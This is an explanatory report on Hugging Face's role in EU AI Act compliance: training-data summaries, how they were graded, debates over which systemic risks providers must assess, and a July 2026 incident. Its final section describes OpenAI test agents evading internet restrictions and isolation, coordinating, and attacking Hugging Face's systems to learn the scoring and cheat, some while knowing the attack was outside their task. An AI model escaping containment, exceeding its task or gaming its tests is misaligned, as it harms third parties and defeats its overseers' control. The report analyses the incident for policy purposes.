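In the second part, on sources, Hugging Face names and links to eight large public datasets, and links to a full list of those used in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. It reports using no licensed, private or user data and doing no crawling of its own. It generated some data with Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, two open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

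In the third part, which covers opt-outs and illegal content, Hugging Face relies on the people who originally curated the datasets. It says all the crawled text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages whose crawler obeys robots.txt. Some datasets have their own opt-out systems, and the developers used the latest public version of each so that earlier removals would carry over. For illegal content, Hugging Face points mainly to classifiers that select educational text, which probably reduce the amount of illegal material but aren't meant for that purpose.

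Hugging Face itself curated three of the eight datasets (FineWeb-Edu, FineMath and SmolTalk2), which are in its own accounts on the Hub. For these, it relies on its own earlier filtering, which it could have described in the summary.

A newspaper publisher could use this summary to identify the datasets, download them and search for its articles. It would learn far more this way than from a list of top domains, but the search would take technical skill and a lot of storage. The summary alone would not show whether the newspaper's site was included.

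The publisher also couldn't be sure that its opt-out had worked. A robots.txt rule added last year covers neither pages Common Crawl collected before then nor copies of an article on other websites. The summary does not specify which datasets recognise opt-outs made in other ways.

Hugging Face did no crawling for SmolLM3, so the template did not require it to list any domains. Its summary therefore lacks the domain list that Jernite had praised in the blueprint. This matters less for SmolLM3, since anyone can inspect the datasets, but in general a developer can avoid the list by using text that someone else has crawled.

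### How the published summaries compare

Dick Blankvoort and Harshvardhan Pandit, of the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, worked with Maximilian Gahntz of Mozilla to build a test of these summaries. It breaks the template into 242 checks, such as whether the provider gives contact details and whether its links work. An assessor marks each check as met, partly met or not met. Important checks count up to 25 times as much as minor ones, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *Methodology*. Each summary gets one grade for transparency, which is how clearly and fully the provider gives the information, and another for usefulness, which is whether people can find, understand and act on it.

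Blankvoort and colleagues assessed five documents in their 2026 paper. SmolLM3's summary scored 82.5% for transparency and 86% for usefulness, a B+ on both. It did well on public data sources but lost marks because Hugging Face left out a field about synthetic data and entered the Qwen models in the wrong place. The interactive web page was also hard to save or export. Apertus, an open model from the Swiss AI Initiative, did best, with an A and an A+. Phi-4, an open-weight model from Microsoft, got a D and an F, although Microsoft had not labelled the assessed file as its official summary.

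The grades measure the quality of the document, and only for the parts of the template that apply. Hugging Face scored 100% for transparency on crawled data by answering that it had done no crawling. One assessor scored the summaries and another checked the scores, rather than each scoring them independently.

The study has several links to Hugging Face. Gahntz helped write the blueprint that Hugging Face's staff had advised on, and co-wrote the guide for developers that the company published in August 2025. Mozilla funded the research. There is no sign that these links helped SmolLM3, which came fourth of five for transparency and third for usefulness. Others can repeat the scoring using the published checks.

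In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz found no training data summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. In their paper that March, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, they argued that if small open-source teams could produce a summary, well-funded laboratories could too. By 2 December all six companies had published at least one. A likely reason is that the Commission gained the power to impose fines in August.

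On that date, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* counted 80 summaries, of which 64 had grades, and listed 46 models that appeared to need one but had none. The graded models include:

| Model | Developer | Open-weight? | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | Yes | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | Yes | A | A+ |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | Yes | B+ | B+ |
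| Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | Nvidia | Yes | B | C+ |
| Gemma 4 | Google | Yes | C+ | C |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | No | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | No | C+ | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | Yes | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | Yes | D | F |

Hugging Face's view that openness brings transparency holds for some open developers but not for open weights in general. Of the ten summaries with at least a B+ on both scales, seven come from Pleias, the Swiss AI Initiative, OpenLLM France and Hugging Face, which all release models openly. But two of the three lowest-ranked summaries are for the open-weight models DeepSeek-V4 and Phi-4. Google's open-weight Gemma 4 has the same grades as its closed Gemini 3 Pro, and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS has no summary.

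How well a developer documents its training data probably depends more on what the data is and how willing the developer is to describe it than on whether it publishes the weights. A team that uses public datasets can link to them, while a company that uses scraped or licensed data has more to explain and more reason to withhold details.

The AI Office is now investigating whether providers have met the summary requirement, according to Euractiv reporting cited by the AI Accountability Lab. The lab considers low-quality summaries potential breaches, but its grades are not legal findings, and the AI Office can apply its own standard.

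## Choosing which systemic risks developers must assess

The open-source exemption does not cover GPAI models with systemic risk, so their providers must assess and reduce those risks. The Act describes systemic risks only broadly, as large-scale threats to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society from the most capable models. The Code of Practice turns that description into a list of risks, and Hugging Face objected to the list in both the first and third drafts.

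### Open models above the threshold

In August 2025, Hugging Face's guide for developers listed "currently no examples" of a systemic-risk model under a free and open-source licence. Open-weight models above 10^25 FLOP already existed. The guide placed Mistral's Large 2 above that level, but its public weights carry a research licence. Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion training tokens, took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and its licence requires the largest companies to ask Meta for permission. Under these licences, neither model could have qualified for the open-source exemption anyway.

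It is harder to tell whether newer models exceed the threshold, because developers often keep training details secret. Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in October 2026, according to The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. If the model uses every parameter for every token, it would have crossed the threshold after only 1.7 trillion training tokens. But models this large usually use a fraction of their parameters at a time, and if Large 4 uses 40 billion, it would have needed about 42 trillion tokens. An open-source model above the threshold may therefore already exist, but Large 4's size alone isn't enough to confirm it.

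A model above the compute threshold is only presumed to pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute if it has equivalent capabilities, and a provider whose model exceeds the threshold can present evidence that it poses no systemic risk. Hugging Face's guide suggests this last option for very large models built mainly for research.

### Objections to the first draft

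In December 2024, Jernite and Trevelin criticized all six systemic risks listed in the first draft of the Code.

| Risk in the first draft | Hugging Face's objection | Place in the final Code |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Based on specific harms, but hard to tie to measurable features of a model | Providers must always assess it |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks | A remote concern, according to recent research | Providers must always assess them |
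| Loss of control | Speculative, with no clear definition or account of how harm would occur | Providers must always assess it |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Too dependent on context to evaluate or reduce in the model itself | Providers must always assess it |
| Automated use of AI in research | Not a risk in itself, though it could increase other risks | A possible source of other risks |
| Large-scale discrimination | Same objection as for cyber offence | One of many further examples to consider |

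They attributed the list to the safety frameworks that several large developers had already published on the same topics. Drafters who needed the companies' agreement would naturally start with risks the companies were willing to discuss. But this meant a few firms had chosen the risks, defined them and decided how to measure them, often using elaborate scenarios that outsiders couldn't test.

Jernite and Trevelin argued that this put small developers at a disadvantage because they rely on methods that researchers have published and checked. Where no such methods exist, a large company can pay its own staff to produce an evaluation, whether or not the result is meaningful, but a small team has no method to use.

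They also thought the list missed the most likely source of harm, careless commercial deployment on a huge scale. They compared it to the global outage caused by a failure at the security company CrowdStrike. A model sold as able to write secure code could cause something similar if critical systems came to depend on it. Another model might badly summarise people's histories for officials deciding who gets unemployment benefits.

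The list's origin is a reason to check it, but doesn't show that the risks are imaginary. Large laboratories see the most capable models first and may notice a danger before anyone else. The complaint wasn't only commercial, since the digital rights group CDT (2024) also told the drafters that their list favoured theoretical safety risks over current, documented risks to fundamental rights.

The deployment examples are realistic, but the Act already has separate rules for AI systems used in areas such as public benefits, and the company deploying the system is often better placed to prevent the harm. Jernite and Trevelin answered that model developers can still help by documenting a model's limits and giving downstream developers enough access to test it for their own purposes.

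### Hugging Face's alternative

They proposed three categories, organised by how harm occurs:

- **Inappropriate deployment in critical settings.** Examples include outages from faulty AI-written code and the combined effect on one group of biased decisions by several systems. Researchers could work on formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check software, and on how such biases add up.
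- **Information security at scale.** Widespread use of personal data could make people easier to target through military surveillance, data breaches or misinformation. Researchers could find ways to train on less personal data and test what models can infer about individuals.
- **Abuse that AI makes much cheaper.** Hackers could search terabytes of material for leaked passwords and weaknesses, then exploit them automatically. Researchers could measure a model's useful and harmful abilities together, to see what limiting one would cost the other.

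Jernite and Trevelin also wanted researchers outside the companies to first gather evidence on how design choices, such as the selection of training data, affect risk across many models. A body such as the AI Office's scientific panel would coordinate this research. Developers would supply timely information and apply the findings to their own models. The two expected this to avoid duplicated work, reduce conflicts of interest and produce solutions faster than each company could alone.

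*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) gives the plan some support. It surveyed 76 experts in fields from AI safety to discrimination, who considered many of 27 possible measures effective and technically feasible. Three stood out: sharing information about incidents and security, independent audits before release, and risk assessments before release. Experts could evidently agree on useful procedures without agreeing on how to measure every danger. But the survey recorded opinions about the measures without testing them, and it also supports the early risk assessments that Hugging Face considered impractical for some of the listed risks.

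The plan's main weakness is that a company can release a new model before outside researchers have gathered enough evidence to put its dangers on a list. The plan would also need a well-staffed public body. The Code's chairs, the independent experts who led its drafting, wanted the AI Office's safety unit to have 100 staff. By July 2026, the unit responsible for enforcing the rules on advanced models had 36, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

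### The third draft and the "5-15 companies"

By the third draft, in March 2025, the compulsory list had shrunk to four: cyber offence, CBRN risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Hugging Face welcomed several other changes, including stronger standards of evidence, less repeated testing of models derived from earlier ones, and a way to update the list regularly.

Hugging Face now accepted cyber offence as the most concrete of the four risks, because the harm could occur in specific, plausible ways and developers could measure and reduce the risk. Testing might be expensive for small developers at first, but Hugging Face expected collaboration to bring the cost down.

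It disputed the other three:

- On biological risk, it quoted a study that found current language models and biological AI tools "do not pose an immediate risk" and called for better methods of assessing future ones.
- On manipulation, it saw no convincing evidence that more capable models played a major role in problems such as misinformation on online platforms. Developers could also decide for themselves what counted as "harmful" and "manipulation", even where their commercial interests conflicted with public health.
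- It called loss of control "closer to a science-fiction scenario" than to a plausible hazard. The research cited in the drafters' FAQ, it argued, came mainly from companies that benefit when their models seem powerful, described the models in overly human terms, and revealed too little about their training.

As a fallback, Hugging Face asked the drafters to move the three disputed risks to an optional list until the next review, expected in two years. Large developers could keep studying them, and smaller ones wouldn't have to produce assessments without an agreed method. The drawback is that a company with a dangerous model could choose not to assess it for these risks.

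The drafters had tried to reassure open developers that only "5-15 companies" would have these duties. Hugging Face doubted this, because small teams were increasingly matching the best models by building on open work. It also noted that the drafters mostly wrote of requirements proportionate to the risk rather than to the developer's size.

The chairs later shared part of this concern. In their statement in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the final text, they confirmed they had written the rules for about 5 to 15 providers. But they warned that hundreds of models could pass the 10^25 FLOP threshold within a few years. They asked the Commission to consider raising it, using measures other than compute, and giving providers a quick way to contest the presumption. Unlike Hugging Face, which wanted fewer compulsory risks, the chairs proposed covering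 fewer developers.

### What the final Code requires

The final Code kept all four risks. It also requires providers to look for others that could affect public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Its examples include major accidents, damage to critical infrastructure, loss of privacy and concentration of power. Partnership on AI had requested this wider range during the drafting and welcomed it in *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*.

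Some of Hugging Face's concerns about deployment therefore returned, with providers expected to consider unreliable performance and inappropriate use as possible sources of risk. But a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, so careless use of an ordinary chatbot could still fall outside the list.

The Code lets smaller firms comply in simpler ways and may exempt them from some reporting. Any provider can also do less work if its model is at least as safe as a suitable reference model. To make that comparison, the provider needs detailed information about the reference model, including access to its weights. A well-documented open model could therefore save other developers work in a way that a competitor's closed model could not. This fits Hugging Face's case for shared research, although a small company whose model has no suitable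 reference model must still assess all four risks.

### The case for assessing uncertain risks

The final text explicitly rejects the idea that providers should wait for scientific consensus. Signatories accept the precautionary principle for risks they cannot yet fully assess from the available data, and they must account for likely improvements in models. The reasoning is that some harms could be severe enough to justify testing even if unlikely, and that firm evidence might arrive only after a disaster.

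Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, apply the same reasoning to loss of control. They argue that governments can prepare for it now, and note that it already appears in a Californian law, a US Senate bill and the EU Code. Large developers will have to study the danger because of this interest from legislators, although the interest doesn't make it more likely.

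Open-weight models are also harder to control after release. If one proves dangerous, its developer can't add safeguards to copies on other people's computers, block their users or switch them off, as it could with a hosted model. People with copies can also train the model to ignore its original safeguards. Elizabeth Seger and colleagues argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) that some future models might therefore be too dangerous to release openly, at least at first. Under the Code, harm that is difficult to reverse is a mark of systemic risk, and providers should consider how they release a model and how easily someone could remove its guardrails.

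Hugging Face replies that open models let independent researchers check developers' claims, including claims about these risks. It also argues that if only rich companies can perform the required assessments, the rules will concentrate the technology in their hands. It therefore criticised the third draft for dropping earlier wording that encouraged large companies to share evaluation results.

The value of scrutiny is a good reason to publish evaluation methods and give researchers early access. But scrutiny doesn't solve the problem of irreversible release, because a researcher who finds a danger afterwards can't remove it from existing copies. The cost of testing is an obstacle for small developers, but shared tests or public funding would address it more directly than making the assessment optional.

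### Biological, persuasion and cyber risks since 2025

Large laboratories soon expressed less confidence about biological risk than the study Hugging Face had quoted. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic said it had strengthened the safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training obtain biological weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent two months later, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Both companies were judging their own products, an arrangement Hugging Face distrusts, and neither had shown that its model was dangerous, but their precautions undermine the case for making the assessment optional.

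OpenAI also showed that a developer can test biological risk before publishing weights. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace and colleagues trained the company's open-weight model, gpt-oss, to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and it still fell short of the level OpenAI considers dangerous. This answers Hugging Face's complaint that developers had no meaningful way to investigate the risk, though few small teams could afford the same experiment.

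The final Code partly addresses Hugging Face's complaint about vague definitions in the case of manipulation. It describes this risk as distorting the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or powerful decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, especially when people can't reasonably detect the influence. But each developer still sets its own criteria for how much risk is acceptable.

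The definition also doesn't settle whether more capable models make misinformation on online platforms worse, which was Hugging Face's other doubt.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre shared Hugging Face's view that AI-assisted hacking was a concrete risk. In its May 2025 assessment, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, it predicted that AI would almost certainly make parts of cyber intrusion more effective and efficient, and so make threats more frequent and intense.

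This is close to the cheap, automated abuse that Jernite and Trevelin described in 2024. Open models could make such abuse harder to stop, since nobody can withdraw a model from attackers who have already downloaded it. But the Code may do little about this, because a cheap model may well fall below the systemic-risk threshold.

### The July 2026 intrusion

In July 2026, AI models acting without human direction attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had been testing how well several models could hack with their safeguards reduced. The models were supposed to stay off the internet, but they got around the restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The main model responsible was for internal research only.

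Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, a safety laboratory, reviewed the behaviour of the agents, each a copy of a model working on its own task. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have joined mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat on it, and some took part despite recognising that the attack was outside their task.

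Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks they discussed came from a group of 198 that none of its models had ever solved. The agents' efforts didn't improve their scores, because they were trying to get around a check that OpenAI wasn't using.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and service credentials. The company had found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, and did not yet know who was responsible. OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests four days later, although one of its teams had seen early signs in late May that the agents were communicating and accessing the internet without authorisation.

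The Code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". OpenAI failed to direct its agents reliably for several days, so Hugging Face's 2025 description of the risk as barely more than science fiction no longer holds. Hugging Face's objection to evidence from AI companies is also harder to apply here, because it had its own record of more than 17,000 attacker actions.

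The incident was still far from a permanent loss of control. OpenAI stopped the tests once it understood what was happening and quarantined the main model's weights. The agents were trying to pass a test, and Greenblatt (2026) wrote in a summary of the review that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. The test encouraged hacking and used fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products, so it provides little evidence of how often such behaviour would occur in normal use.

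The main model in the incident was closed, so openness did not cause the incident either. But OpenAI expects open models to reach comparable abilities soon. Everyone who runs such a model would then have to contain it, and many would have fewer resources than OpenAI.

The review also gives Hugging Face a good argument for stronger outside scrutiny. The investigators took no payment from OpenAI, but the company set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. Their remit did not include assessing how well its safeguards worked. Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stood by their conclusions. Researchers with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about discouraging companies.

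OpenAI also informed the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required a report in this case but may not require one in future cases.

The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Delangue said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. He has used the incident to argue for openness. In a statement quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), he said, "AI safety won't be solved by any single company working in secret". ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that he later called for "radical transparency".

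Hugging Face's best evidence comes from its response to the attack. When staff tried to analyse the attacker's commands with leading commercial models, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from a hacker. The team instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own computers, which also kept stolen credentials from leaving the company. Hugging Face now advises other organisations to have such a model ready before an attack, but says this is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.
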